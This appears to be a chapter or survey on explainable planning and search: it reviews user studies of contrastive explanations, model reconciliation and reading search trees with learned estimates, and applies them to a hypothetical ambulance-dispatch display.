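Rachmut, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems*, found that people clearly preferred short explanations. Participants compared explanations that justified a meeting schedule by citing the preferences of two, three or four people. The explanation citing two people was easier to understand for 64% of those who compared it with the one citing three, and for 81% of those who compared it with the one citing four.

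The two findings are compatible. In the meeting example, every part of an explanation was of the same kind, so a longer one simply meant more to read. In sudoku, the longer explanation replaced two rules with a few digits that the reader could see at a glance. A designer can therefore count parts when they are all alike, but should give rules more weight than facts when both occur. Both studies measured only preferences. (Grouping or omitting details can shorten explanations further, as *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026) examines.)

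### How people use conflicts and repairs

Fouilhé and colleagues also measured performance. They asked 131 lay people to plan a family's afternoon with 19 goals, such as shopping, cooking dinner and taking the children to a match. Each goal was worth points, but there was not enough time to achieve them all. The goals produced 224 conflict sets and 313 smallest repairs, too many to read in the 15 minutes participants had. Participants instead asked questions, which the system answered from these sets.

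Half of the participants chose from fixed questions and received answers from templates. The others could type their own questions, and a language model turned the computed sets into conversational answers. The template group averaged 20.5 out of 27 points and the language-model group averaged 20.8, a difference well within chance. The language-model group nevertheless rated the explanations significantly more helpful.

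Every group received explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much the conflict sets helped. Fouilhé and colleagues rely on an earlier study for that. In the language-model group, people who asked more questions scored higher (a correlation of 0.33), but more motivated people may have both asked more and tried harder. The goals and time limits were given and correct, so the task did not test whether explanations help people find a false label, which is the help the dispatcher most needs from a sufficient reason.

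People in the study's language-model group asked whether they could add a goal far more often than they asked why one was missing, partly because the system kept suggesting the first question. When people answered such questions for the researchers, they never considered giving up a goal that the plan already met. A display should therefore distinguish "yes" from "yes, if you give up another goal".

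*RADAR-X* (2020), which describes a planning interface, considers two ways to let people resolve a conflict among the actions they propose. In one, the system presents conflict sets one at a time until the user has removed enough actions for the rest to work. This shows the user why each action must be removed. In the other, the system computes the largest workable parts of the proposal and the user picks one. This requires only one decision, but the system has to search many more combinations before it can show anything.

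Whichever form a designer chooses, the screen should offer suggested questions that people can click. In a pilot for the family-planning study, people struggled to think of questions and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. In the main study, people in the language-model group chose 62% of their questions from the suggestions.

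## Answering "why this and not that?"

A dispatcher who expected the ambulance to take the underpass on route C will want to know why the system chose route A instead. A contrastive explanation answers this question by comparing the result with the one alternative the person has in mind. A sufficient reason answers a broader question, because it lists everything that forces the result.

### What people ask about plans

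Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, asked 15 people with no background in planning to watch three animated plans and write down their questions. In the animations, a family crossed a river, trucks and aeroplanes delivered packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. The researchers classed 151 of the 168 questions (90%) as contrastive questions about choices in the plan. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman when the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Only 11 questions asked "what" or "how". For two of the animations, the researchers had asked for questions about the plan's decisions, which favours "why". But participants could ask anything about the river crossing, and 65 of their 67 questions about it were also why-questions.

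The researchers sorted the contrastive questions into seven types. The examples below are invented but refer to a warehouse plan from the same paper. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to move two pallets between six shelves, and a robot must prepare a shelf before a pallet can go on it. In the plan, Tom prepares shelf 6 and then shelf 1, then moves to shelf 2 to make room. Jerry carries both pallets.

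| Type of question | Example | Number asked |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | Why does Tom drive to shelf 2? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, and not that one? | After preparing shelf 6, why does Tom drive on instead of loading the pallet there? | 35 |
| Why is this action not in the plan? | Why does Tom never load the second pallet? | 17 |
| Why this order? | Why does Tom prepare shelf 6 before shelf 1? | 10 |
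| Why does this happen outside a certain period? | Why does Jerry unload the second pallet after time 15, and not before? | 6 |
| Why at this time, and not at least so much earlier or later? | Why does Jerry leave shelf 5 at time 8, and not at least two units later? | 6 |
| Why does this not happen within a certain period? | Why does Tom not prepare shelf 1 before time 8? | 2 |

The other 17 questions were out of scope. They included the "what" and "how" questions and some about the animation, such as why a square had changed colour.

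The 90% figure depends partly on how the researchers counted. The most common type of question asks why an action is in the plan. Where a participant had named no alternative, the researchers read the question as "rather than not being used". Only 35 questions named a different action the participant had expected. The study is therefore good evidence that people ask about particular choices, but weaker evidence that they usually have a specific alternative in mind. The participants also knew the rules and had no reason to doubt the facts, so they were unlikely to ask questions like "is the underpass really flooded?"

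The right answer to a "why" question depends on which alternative the person has in mind. Krarup and colleagues retell a story in which someone asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he replies, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robs banks rather than shops, but not why he robs anything. "Why route A?" is just as ambiguous, so the screen should let the dispatcher tap the route they want to compare it with.

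### Turning the question into a second search

Krarup and colleagues answer these questions with a procedure that works with many existing planners.

1. The person asks a question about the plan, such as "Why does Tom never load the second pallet?"
2. The program turns the question into a constraint: Tom must load the second pallet.
3. It adds the constraint to the problem model and leaves everything else unchanged.
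4. The planner solves the restricted problem.
5. The program shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences. The person can then accept one of them or ask another question.

For the third step, the program adds a new fact to the model, "Tom has loaded the second pallet". This fact is false at the start, the loading action makes it true, and the goal now requires it. The planner needs no special feature for this, because it receives only a slightly different problem.

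The original warehouse plan takes 20.0 time units and the restricted one 23.5, so having Tom load the pallet adds 3.5 units. Robots cannot prepare a shelf while carrying a pallet, so Tom first prepares both shelves and then drives back to shelf 6 for the pallet. Jerry has to wait at shelf 5 in the meantime, because two robots cannot be at the same shelf. The interface highlights the changed actions and the added time, but the user has to work out these causes.

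When the dispatcher asks "why not B?", the system adds the constraint "use route B" and searches again. The second search returns a time of 15 minutes, so the screen can display "Route B is open but takes three minutes longer."

Answering "Why not C?" takes one more step. With the constraint "use route C", the problem has no solution, and a conflict set shows that the label "underpass flooded" is the cause. The program can drop that label and search again, which gives nine minutes. The screen then shows "Route C would take 9 minutes, but its underpass is flooded in the image from 14:10", with a button that opens the image. The dispatcher can see that a single label rules out the faster route, and can check that label against the image.

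The constraint does not always capture what the person meant. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to prepare shelf 4, which no pallet needs, the planner added that action and left the rest of the plan much the same. The action satisfied the constraint but achieved nothing else. A program can test for this by deleting the forced action and checking whether the plan still works. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (Liu, McAreavey and Liu, 2024) reports a related problem with a system that runs home appliances when electricity is cheap. Some participants wanted to ask why the washing machine ran at one time and not another. The system could only add to the existing requirements, so these questions tended to produce an extra wash.

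Sometimes the person's alternative is better. Krarup and colleagues automatically generated 840 constraints for benchmark problems, and on the harder problems many of them led to better plans than the original. In one case the plan's duration fell by a third, from 256 to 171 time units. A constraint cannot improve on a plan that is proved best, because it only removes options. When the plan is only the best found so far, a constraint can steer the search towards a better one, and the screen should then show clearly that the person's suggestion improves the plan.

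In 86 of the 840 cases, the planner found no plan within its time limit, but it did not prove any of these problems impossible. The only answer to "why not?" in these cases is that the planner found no such plan in three minutes.

An unfinished search also makes the difference between two plans uncertain. Suppose the original search has found a solution of cost c and proved a lower bound L, while the restricted search has found a solution of cost c′ and proved a bound L′. The true extra cost of the person's alternative is then

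at least L′ − c and at most c′ − L.

If the search has found a 12-minute route with a lower bound of 11 minutes, and a 15-minute alternative with a lower bound of 14, the alternative takes between two and four minutes longer, so "three minutes longer" would be too precise.

People often ask several questions in a row, and each one can add a constraint to those before it. In a second test, Krarup and colleagues added up to 12 constraints to each of 30 problems. With all 12 in place, the planner still found a plan within five minutes for 20 of the problems. When it failed, the cause was usually a single awkward constraint, so the interface should let people withdraw one constraint without starting again.

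### Two plans from one problem model

Both plans in a comparison come from the same problem model and the same perceived facts. If Weir Lane is flooded but the network labelled it open, the answer to "why not B?" is still that B takes three minutes longer. The dispatcher may have asked because something about route A seemed wrong, and the answer gives them a reason to keep it.

An error that affects both options matters less in a comparison than an error that affects only one. If every real travel time is 20% longer than the model's figure, route A takes 14.4 minutes and route B 18, so A is still faster. If only A's time is wrong, B becomes faster once A takes more than 15 minutes, which is 25% longer than the model's figure. The screen could show this threshold next to the difference, because a dispatcher who knows the roads can judge whether a 15-minute drive on route A is plausible.

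Like a sufficient reason, a comparison cannot show a rule that the model lacks. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' study objected that the dryer should run after the washing machine has finished. The developers had left this rule out, partly to save computation, so none of the schedules that participants compared took it into account. Questions are also limited to the actions and objects in the model, so a dispatcher cannot ask "why not send a boat?" if the model has no boats. A free-text field for such remarks would at least get them to the people who maintain the model.

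### When the person and the model disagree

A plan can look wrong because the person's assumptions differ from those in the problem model. Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and others introduced in 2017, looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's assumptions that makes the plan look right. As *RADAR-X* sets out the definition, let π be the planner's best plan, H the person's assumptions, and E a set of corrections that bring H closer to the problem model. The explanation is the smallest E for which

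cost of π under H + E = lowest cost of any plan under H + E.

In an invented example, the dispatcher's picture of the roads differs from the model in three places.

| | Problem model | Dispatcher's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 12 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Route B | 15 minutes, because of roadworks | 11 minutes |
| Route C | underpass flooded | open, 9 minutes |

Under the dispatcher's assumptions, C is the best route. Correcting only for the flooded underpass makes B the best at 11 minutes, and correcting only for the roadworks on B leaves C the best at 9. With both corrections, A takes 13 minutes and B takes 15, so the recommendation of A makes sense. The explanation therefore mentions the flood and the roadworks but leaves out the dispatcher's wrong time for A, because that error doesn't affect the choice.

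*RADAR-X* uses a narrower version for contrastive questions. It looks for the fewest corrections that rule out the person's proposal. If the dispatcher asks only "why not C?", the system can mention the flooded underpass and leave out the roadworks.

The program finds the corrections by trying sets of differences and checking each one with a planner, which can take a lot of computation. *RADAR-X* therefore uses a quicker test. The resulting explanations are still valid but sometimes longer than necessary.

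The shortest explanation can leave a misunderstanding uncorrected. In an example from *RADAR-X*, a fire chief wants to post on social media and also brief the press, and to send both small and large fire engines. In the planner's model, the post makes a separate briefing unnecessary and unavailable, and the two kinds of engine cannot go out together. Either fact alone rules out the chief's proposal, so the system explains only the problem with the briefing. A chief who then dropped the briefing would learn about the conflict between the engines only after proposing both kinds again. Listing every correction that affects the proposal would be more useful to a person who has time.

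*RADAR-X* also assumes that the person's assumptions are available to the system in advance. A dispatch system has no access to what a dispatcher heard on the radio a minute ago. It could treat the question as a clue, but someone who asks "why not C?" may believe that the underpass is open, or may have forgotten that route C uses it. Krarup and colleagues avoid this problem by making no assumption about why the person is asking.

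A more serious weakness is that reconciliation corrects only the person. If a crew has just driven through the underpass and found it dry, the dispatcher is right and the label is wrong. The method would still return "the underpass is flooded" as the explanation, and a dispatcher who accepted it would replace a correct belief with a false one.

The same calculation can help correct either the dispatcher or the model if the display presents each difference as a question. For example, it could show "Underpass: flooded in the 14:10 image. Do you have newer information?" with the choices "keep" and "mark as open". If the dispatcher marks it as open, the search runs again and returns route C. The difference in the roadworks needs other evidence, such as the date of the council's notice. Since either the dispatcher or the model can be wrong, the display should give the source and time of each assumption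 in the model.

*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people find errors in the problem model. The 22 participants reviewed six plans for four robots to carry out seven rescue tasks. The researchers had planted five errors in the model in four of the six plans, such as a wrong speed for a vehicle or a missing requirement for a task. Participants could propose a different assignment of robots, see how it compared with the plan, and correct the model.

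Both groups received contrastive explanations. One group saw a table of how much longer or shorter each robot would take, or just an error message if the participant's proposal was impossible. The other group also saw the model's figures behind the difference. In one case, the explanation gave the ambulance's speed as 40 metres per second instead of the correct 8. Anyone who read that line could spot the planted error, while the table showed only that the alternative took longer.

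| | Differences in time only | With the model's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected | 29.5% | 62.7% |
| Unnecessary changes, on average | 5.24 | 1.33 |
| Right about whether the final model was correct | 22.7% | 18.2% |

Showing the figures helped people repair the model but didn't help them tell whether they had finished. Three quarters of the scenarios in the better group still contained at least one error at the end. The study had no group without explanations, so it supports one kind of contrastive explanation over another but doesn't show that either is better than none. It also involved no neural network, though a wrong speed in the model is a fair stand-in for a wrong label. For the dispatcher, the answer to "why not B?" should list the travel times and road labels that the search used. The service should not treat "looks fine now" as evidence that the map is correct.

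### Naming the cause of a difference

"Route B takes three minutes longer" describes a difference without giving its cause. For *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues asked twenty people eight questions each about why a changed plan took longer or had become impossible. Of the 160 explanations, 123 gave a cause and 37 only described the difference.

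The researchers wanted to know whether these explanations match a method that programs can use. The program removes one detail from both versions of the problem, such as a rule or a minimum duration, and solves both again. If the difference disappears, the detail is a cause. Two numbers describe how good a cause it is:

share of the gap closed = 1 − (gap without the detail / original gap)

change to the original plan = |original cost − cost without the detail| / original cost

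In one of the study's tasks, a truck had to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. A refrigerated truck could visit the grocer first, which took 10 + 15 = 25 minutes of driving. An unrefrigerated truck had to visit the butcher first, before the meat spoiled, which took 20 + 15 = 35 minutes. Removing the rule about spoiling is a good explanation of the gap because it would let both trucks take the 25-minute route, leaving the refrigerated truck's original plan unchanged. Letting every drive take as little as five minutes would also close the gap, since both trucks would then need 10 minutes. But it would cut the original plan's driving time by 60% and explain little about why the two trucks differ.

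Of the explanations people wrote, 94% referred to at least one detail that a program could remove in this way. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because almost any reason that mentions a rule or a duration would count. The more informative result is that 60% of the 265 details closed the gap completely when removed, while 18% made no difference. For example, when a satellite needed a second camera, many people blamed the time it took to switch the camera on, although that happened at the same time as other work. A program that checks each cause by solving the problem again would avoid such mistakes, if its model is accurate.

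The study did not test whether such explanations help anyone, but they would at least give a dispatcher something to check. For example, if the program reported that route B is slower because of a 30 km/h limit on Mill Road, a dispatcher who knows that ambulances may exceed the limit could question the model.

### Satisfaction, understanding and better decisions

Most studies of plan explanations measure how people feel about a plan, which is weak evidence of whether they can judge it. Liu and colleagues had 128 people review weekly appliance schedules for two fictional users, Alice, who works office hours, and Bob, who works nights. About half saw only the schedules. The others also had to ask at least five questions about each one, and received a second schedule with the change in the electricity bill. Everyone then rated the schedules from 1 to 7.

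| Average rating | Schedule only | With questions and answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, Alice | 5.34 | 5.72 | 0.033 |
| Satisfaction, Bob | 5.02 | 5.63 | 0.01 |
| Usefulness, Alice | 5.57 | 5.94 | 0.029 |
| Usefulness, Bob | 5.20 | 5.58 | 0.076 |
| Easy to understand, Alice | 5.22 | 5.58 | 0.055 |
| Easy to understand, Bob | 5.08 | 5.33 | 0.169 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, satisfaction rose significantly for both schedules and usefulness for one, but ease of understanding did not rise significantly for either. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvement. Two-sided tests, which can also detect harm, would double the p-values and leave only satisfaction with Bob's schedule below 0.05. The study did not measure whether people could tell a good schedule from a bad one. The median session lasted 55 minutes with questions and 15 minutes without, mostly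 because the planner needed about two minutes for each new answer.

Krarup and colleagues tested their interface with 20 participants. Those who saw the differences and costs highlighted gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, against 3 for those who saw the two plans without highlighting. Both groups could ask questions and see re-solved plans, so the comparison measures the effect of the highlighting. Several participants who saw the highlighting still wanted to know the rules or the logic behind an action, which a list of differences does not provide.

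Explanations had mixed effects on people's ratings of their own understanding in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (Chen, Boggess and Feng, 2020), which showed 100 people robot routes on three grid maps with seven kinds of explanation. Adding a reason to a step, such as "because it leads to the shortest route", raised the ratings. Explaining only the critical steps lowered them. The researchers predicted that the full contrastive text, which combined reasons with a selection of critical steps, would raise understanding. It did not, although people got through it faster than a complete list of steps. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that contrastive explanations can increase understanding. The study's trust ratings cannot show whether people would have trusted a wrong explanation, because every explanation was correct.

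The best evidence of better judgement comes from *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, which deals with plans that balance several goals under uncertainty. In its experiment, a robot had to deliver a package quickly, with few collisions, and without disturbing people in private areas. Each participant received a price list, such as one dollar per second of travel, and had to decide whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Half of the routes were the best available, and the robot had chosen the other half using different priorities.

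All participants saw the route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw up to three alternatives, with an explanation of what each would improve, what it would worsen, and why the robot had rejected it. To find the alternatives, the program took each goal in turn and searched for a good route that did better on it. If no route could do better on a goal, the explanation included that too.

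Among the 99 people whose answers the researchers analysed, the explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 7). That would raise a 50% chance of being right to 79%. Their confidence also rose, by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

The alternatives may account for much of this gain. Someone who sees only one route can evaluate it but cannot easily tell whether a better one exists. Someone who also sees three strong alternatives can compare them all, whether or not they follow the robot's reasoning. That would still be a benefit, and a search procedure can supply such alternatives before anyone asks. The dispatcher's display could describe route B as "Three minutes longer, but open in 98 of 100 such calls, against 86 for route A." A dispatcher whose patient can safely wait three more minutes might then reasonably choose B.

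## Showing a search that relies on learned estimates

The search that compared routes A and B could follow each one all the way to the patient, but many searches have to stop earlier. Suppose a dispatcher has two free ambulances, and the system recommends one because of how the choice would affect later calls. The system can work through the next half hour, but not through every way the rest of the evening might go. Its recommendation therefore depends on a learned evaluation, which here is a network's estimate of how well placed the service would be after that half hour.

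### How an estimate reaches the top of the tree

Researchers have mostly studied such searches in games. The program builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move and reply. The network gives every end position a value, such as the chance of winning, and the program passes these values back up by a rule called minimax. The program keeps the highest value on its own turn and the lowest on the opponent's turn, because a good opponent would choose the reply that leads to it.

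| Own move | Opponent's reply | Network's estimate | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | attack on the left | 90% | 40% |
| | attack on the right | 40% | |
| Defend | attack on the left | 70% | 55% |
| | attack on the right | 55% | |

In this invented example, the program defends and reports a 55% chance of winning. The main line is "defend, attack on the right". The 55% is the network's estimate for the position at the end of that line, copied up the tree unchanged, so a person can check the figure by judging that position. To check the choice to defend, the person also needs to see the estimate that ruled out advancing. If the true value after "advance, attack on the right" were 60% instead of the estimated 40%, advancing would be better, but a display limited to the main line would not show that estimate.

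Displays often state how deep a search went, such as "looked 50 half-moves ahead", but this is true only of some lines. According to the FAQ of the chess program Stockfish, depth counts half-moves, and a program that examined every move would reach a depth of perhaps 8 to 10. Stockfish goes much deeper by dropping most branches and extending important ones, such as checks. At high depths, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. At depth 50, that makes 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million positions. A search of every move, with 30 moves per turn, would reach that number in just under six half-moves. Because Stockfish drops so many branches, it misses some short checkmates that a simpler search would find, according to the FAQ.

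### Exact results and estimates on one scale

Chess also has positions that need no estimate. An endgame table stores the result, with best play on both sides, of every position with only a few pieces left. Programmers compute the table backwards from positions where the game is over, so its entries are exact, while an engine's evaluation of a crowded board is only an estimate.

The chess engine Stockfish prints its estimates and its proven wins on the same scale, which players traditionally read in pawns. Since version 16, it has reported 200.00 for a position that its endgame table lists as won, minus 0.01 for each half-move needed to reach that position. A score of 199.50 therefore means that the engine has found a forced way into a won endgame in 25 moves, while 1.50 means that it estimates an advantage. Someone who reads both scores in pawns will mistake the proven win for a very large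 estimated advantage. A display should replace 199.50 with words, such as "Won: forced in 25 moves".

### What a winning chance means

A score of 1.00 from the chess engine Stockfish once meant an advantage of about one pawn. Its developers now scale the scores so that 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning. A score of 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing, and almost certainly a draw. They fitted this scale to games the engine played against itself, with a minute for each side plus 0.6 seconds per move. Their FAQ warns that the chances depend on the opponent and the time available, and that a player with a negative score can still beat a weak opponent.

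The same score can produce very different percentages. A forum post, *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?*, quotes the formula of the chess site Lichess, where s is the score in hundredths of a pawn:

win % = 50 + 50 × [2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 s)) − 1]

For a score of 1.00, s is 100 and the formula gives 59%. Stockfish's curves give a 50% chance of winning, with nearly all the other games drawn. If a draw counts as half a win, the expected score is 75%. A player could see 59%, 50% or 75% beside the same position, and each could be right for its own definition and set of games.

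A single percentage can also hide how risky a position is. LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that the networks of Leela Chess Zero, another strong program, used to count a draw as half a win, so an expected score of 50% could mean either a certain draw or a game that each side wins half the time. Since July 2019, the networks have estimated the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately, but most chess displays could not yet show all three figures in 2020.

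A user may infer from Stockfish's 50% that the engine, playing an equally strong opponent at that speed, won about half of its games from positions with this score. The user can learn little from the figure about their own chances. Similarly, the ambulance service can learn little about real shifts from its network's estimates if developers trained the network on simulated shifts in which crews always followed the recommendations and never went off sick.

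### Reading the tree in Tug of War

Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, examined whether people can find a program's mistakes by reading its search tree. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error.) They built a game called Tug of War with the engine of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Two players each defend two bases, one in an upper lane and one in a lower lane. Every 30 seconds, each player can choose a lane and buy buildings there that produce one of three types of soldier, or save towards buildings that raise their income. The soldiers march and fight by themselves. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins, and if all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

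The program received a coarse but readable description of the game, so it had no images to misread. Three parts of it were learned:

- a ranking of the possible actions in a situation
- a prediction of the situation 30 seconds later, given both players' actions
- an estimate of the chance of winning from a situation, split by which base would fall

A chess program has the rules built in, so it can always compute which position follows a move. This program had to predict what came next, and if it predicted wrongly, it could score a situation that the game does not allow.

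At each decision, the search kept its own 20 highest-ranked actions and the enemy's 10. From each predicted situation, it looked one step further, keeping 5 of its own actions and 3 of the enemy's. This gives up to 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 end points, all within one minute of play. Some situations allow tens of thousands of actions, so the learned ranking discarded most of them before the search began, without proof that they were worse.

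The interface started with a replay of the game. Users could stop it at any decision and see a graph of the estimated winning chances of the 20 actions, in order. A button then opened the tree, which at first showed only the main line. The tree showed each situation as a small picture of the two lanes, the soldiers and the health of the bases, with the actions between the pictures. Users could add the next-best action at any point, follow it to the end, and place lines side by side to compare them. In one decision, the main line ended with an 88.8% chance of winning, and the line for the fourth-best action ended with 84.0%. The design follows Weld and Bansal's recommendation that people be able to explore a complex system in increasing detail until they are satisfied that they understand it.

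The users were five people who had built the system: three of its main software developers and two designers of the program and its training. They worked together for about four hours in total. They chose 13 games that the program had lost, expecting errors to have contributed to the losses. Early decisions turned out to be useless, because almost every action had the same estimated chance of winning. The team then looked just before points where the estimate suddenly dropped, and at decisions where it varied visibly between actions. They found errors of several kinds:

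| What the tree showed | Why it was wrong | Learned part at fault |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly destroyed base regained health | Damage is permanent | Prediction |
| Purchases in the upper lane changed the number of soldiers in the lower lane | The lanes are independent | Prediction |
| The enemy had two soldiers of a type for which it had no building | Only buildings produce soldiers | Prediction |
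| The game went on after a base had fallen, with some chance of winning | The game was already lost | Evaluation, or the rule for ending a line |
| Two almost identical lines ended with different enemy bases likely to fall | Such a small change should not matter so much | Evaluation |

Anyone who knew the rules could recognise most of these errors, and none required understanding the program's strategy. The fourth shows how an error can reach the recommendation. Minimax passed the value of an impossible situation up to the root, where it raised a losing line above an arguably better one.

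Most of the errors were also easy to describe in general terms, so Lam and colleagues could write a script to look for more of them. The script checked every predicted situation in six lost games for bases that regained health. In four of the six, the error occurred at the decision just before the loss, and some of the predicted gains exceeded 10%. The team did not run the script on games that the program had won, so the count doesn't show that the error caused the losses. The error may appear whenever a base is close to destruction, a situation that was rare late in training because the program usually won.

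The study shows that the people who built a system can find real faults in it this way. However, they already knew how the learned parts worked and where to expect trouble, and no comparison group tried to find faults without the tree. Lam and colleagues compare an unguided review to searching for a needle in a haystack. They also stress that the method depends on situations people can read. Some programs search over internal codes that the network has learned, and a reviewer would not recognise anything in a tree of such codes.

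### Reviewers who had not built the system

The same research group then tested outsiders. According to AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022), reviewers who could explore the program however they liked had very uneven success, which suggested to Alan Fern, one of the researchers, that reviewers needed a structured process. The group adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method from the US Army. For each decision, reviewers establish what was supposed to happen, what happened and why, and what they learned. In two early studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants reported that the method helped them organise their thoughts, and they used the program's predictions to show where it was wrong.

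Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled experiment with 65 people. All had played strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, they watched the program lose a game of Tug of War. The replay stopped at two decisions. At each one, they predicted what the program would do, watched what it did, and looked for problems in its search tree. The tree contained ten known errors, five in the predictions and five in the evaluations.

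Half of the participants marked problems in any order they liked. The others followed the review method. They had to say why they thought the program had acted as it did and what they would change, finish one row of the tree before starting another, and answer the same kind of questions about each problem. They could also give problems their own labels.

| Average per person | Free search | After-action review |
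|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
| Share of reports that matched an error | 11.6% | 17.9% |

The review group found about three times as many errors. The figure in the paper's summary, "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug, is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. The review group also spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. Both groups saw the same tree, so the experiment supports the review method but does not show how much the tree helped.

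The low absolute figures matter more for a designer. Even with the method, people missed more than three quarters of the errors, and Khanna and colleagues had made the task easier than real use by enlarging some errors that pilot participants rarely noticed and showing only 5 of the 20 actions, chosen so that every error was visible. The two-hour sessions were probably too short, but a dispatcher has far less time. Reading a tree therefore belongs in a review after the shift.

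Successful reviewers tended to check simple things. One noticed that the picture showed six marines, a type of soldier, when there should have been nine. Participants who labelled problems in terms of counting, the rules of the game or the program's predictions scored higher, with correlations of about 0.45 to 0.54, though better reviewers may simply write better labels. A computer can make many of these checks faster and more reliably.

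*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) lets users write rules that find suspicious steps in a program's search trees or confirm that things that should stay the same do. Its users were AI researchers. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Avni and Amir, 2023) helps people search recordings of a program's behaviour. Users can pick from a few menus to request, for example, clips in which a self-driving car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. People with some knowledge of AI identified faulty behaviour better with this tool than with a fixed summary. The clips show what a program did but not its search, so they help a reviewer choose which decisions to examine in detail.

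### Why a search finds the network's mistakes

A network's estimates can be right on average and still give a wrong figure at the top of the tree, because the search selects among them. Suppose a system has 20 options that are all equally good, each with a true value of 60%. The network's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of them lie between 55% and 65%. The search picks the option with the highest estimate, which is usually the one that the network has overrated most. If the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, the average excess is

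standard deviation of the errors × average of the largest of n draws from a standard bell curve.

For 20 options, that is 5 × 1.87 = 9.3 points, so the system reports about 69% for an option worth 60%. The excess grows with the number of options:

| Equally good options | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the top estimate | 2.8 points | 5.8 points | 9.3 points | 12.5 points |

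Searching more widely therefore makes the reported value less accurate in this example, even though the network has not changed. The excess largely disappears if one option is much better than the rest, say by 20 points, because the search then nearly always picks that option regardless of errors in the estimates.

Accounting for an opponent's replies lowers the figure. If each of the 20 options has 10 equally good replies, the search takes the lowest of 10 estimates for each option, then the highest of the 20 results. With the same random errors, the final figure is about 3 points too low on average. The final figure in a game can therefore be too high or too low, while a planner without an opponent, such as one that positions ambulances, has only the upward bias.

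Rare, large errors do the most harm. Suppose a network greatly overvalues one situation in 1,000. Someone who checks a single random situation will almost certainly miss the fault, but a planner that compares 3,000 situations has a 95% chance of encountering at least one that is overvalued, and it will recommend the action that leads to it.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from an AI agent that writes machine-learning programs and searches for the best one. The task was to predict which of two chatbots people had preferred, or whether they had called a tie. In one candidate program, the agent's scoring code compared words with numbers, so it returned an error of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions at all. The search ranked this unremarkable program best, and no later candidate could have displaced it. The false score came from a bug rather than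 a learned estimate, but a search exploits both kinds of mistake in the same way.

To prevent this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues had a separate program, rather than the agents, score every candidate on the same hidden data. They then based the final choice on other data that the search had never used. Without this arrangement, their system's average percentile rank in data-science competitions barely changed, from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. With it, the rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. The separate data for the final choice made little difference, so most of the gain came from consistent scoring. Fresh data is still useful for a display, because the winner's score in the search is the highest of many and probably too high, and scoring the winner alone on new data avoids that bias.

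The ambulance system could do the same by simulating a few hundred evenings from the end of the recommended line and reporting the average result instead of the network's estimate. Checking the estimate with a second network takes less computation but is less reliable, because two networks trained on the same shifts may overrate the same situations.

### What to put on the dispatcher's screen

For the choice between two ambulances, the first screen could keep what the search has computed apart from what the network has estimated:

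| Place on the screen | Text |
|---|---|
| Answer | Send ambulance 7: arrives in 7 minutes |
| Status | Best by estimate. Next 30 minutes planned, later calls estimated |
| Expected course | Ambulance 7 takes this call; ambulance 4 covers the south |
| Estimate | 88 of 100 later calls reached on time, in simulated evenings |
| Nearest alternative | Send ambulance 4: arrives in 6 minutes; 86 of 100 later calls on time. Estimates too close to separate |

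The expected course summarizes the search's main line in a few words. Tapping it should open a map of where every ambulance would be at the point where the search stops, because the dispatcher can judge that situation and may know that the road to the south is closed. The estimate appears with the conditions it comes from, so that nobody reads it as a guarantee about tonight.

The last line matters most. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two estimates has a standard deviation of about 7 points. A 2-point lead then favors the wrong ambulance almost four times in ten, if the dispatcher has no other information. According to the road map, ambulance 4 would reach this patient a minute sooner, and that figure is much more reliable than the 2-point lead. A dispatcher who sees both figures can reasonably send ambulance 4, but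 a display showing only "best: ambulance 7" would hide how weak the evidence for that choice is.

Before any of this appears, a program should check the main line and its nearest rival for impossible situations, such as an ambulance in two places or a crew that is free before it has reached the hospital. If it finds one, the screen should withhold the estimate and show only the travel times. The service will discover that the network overrates coverage in the south only by comparing the estimates with what happened on later shifts, because these checks will not detect that error.

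## Attaching evidence that can be checked without trusting the solver

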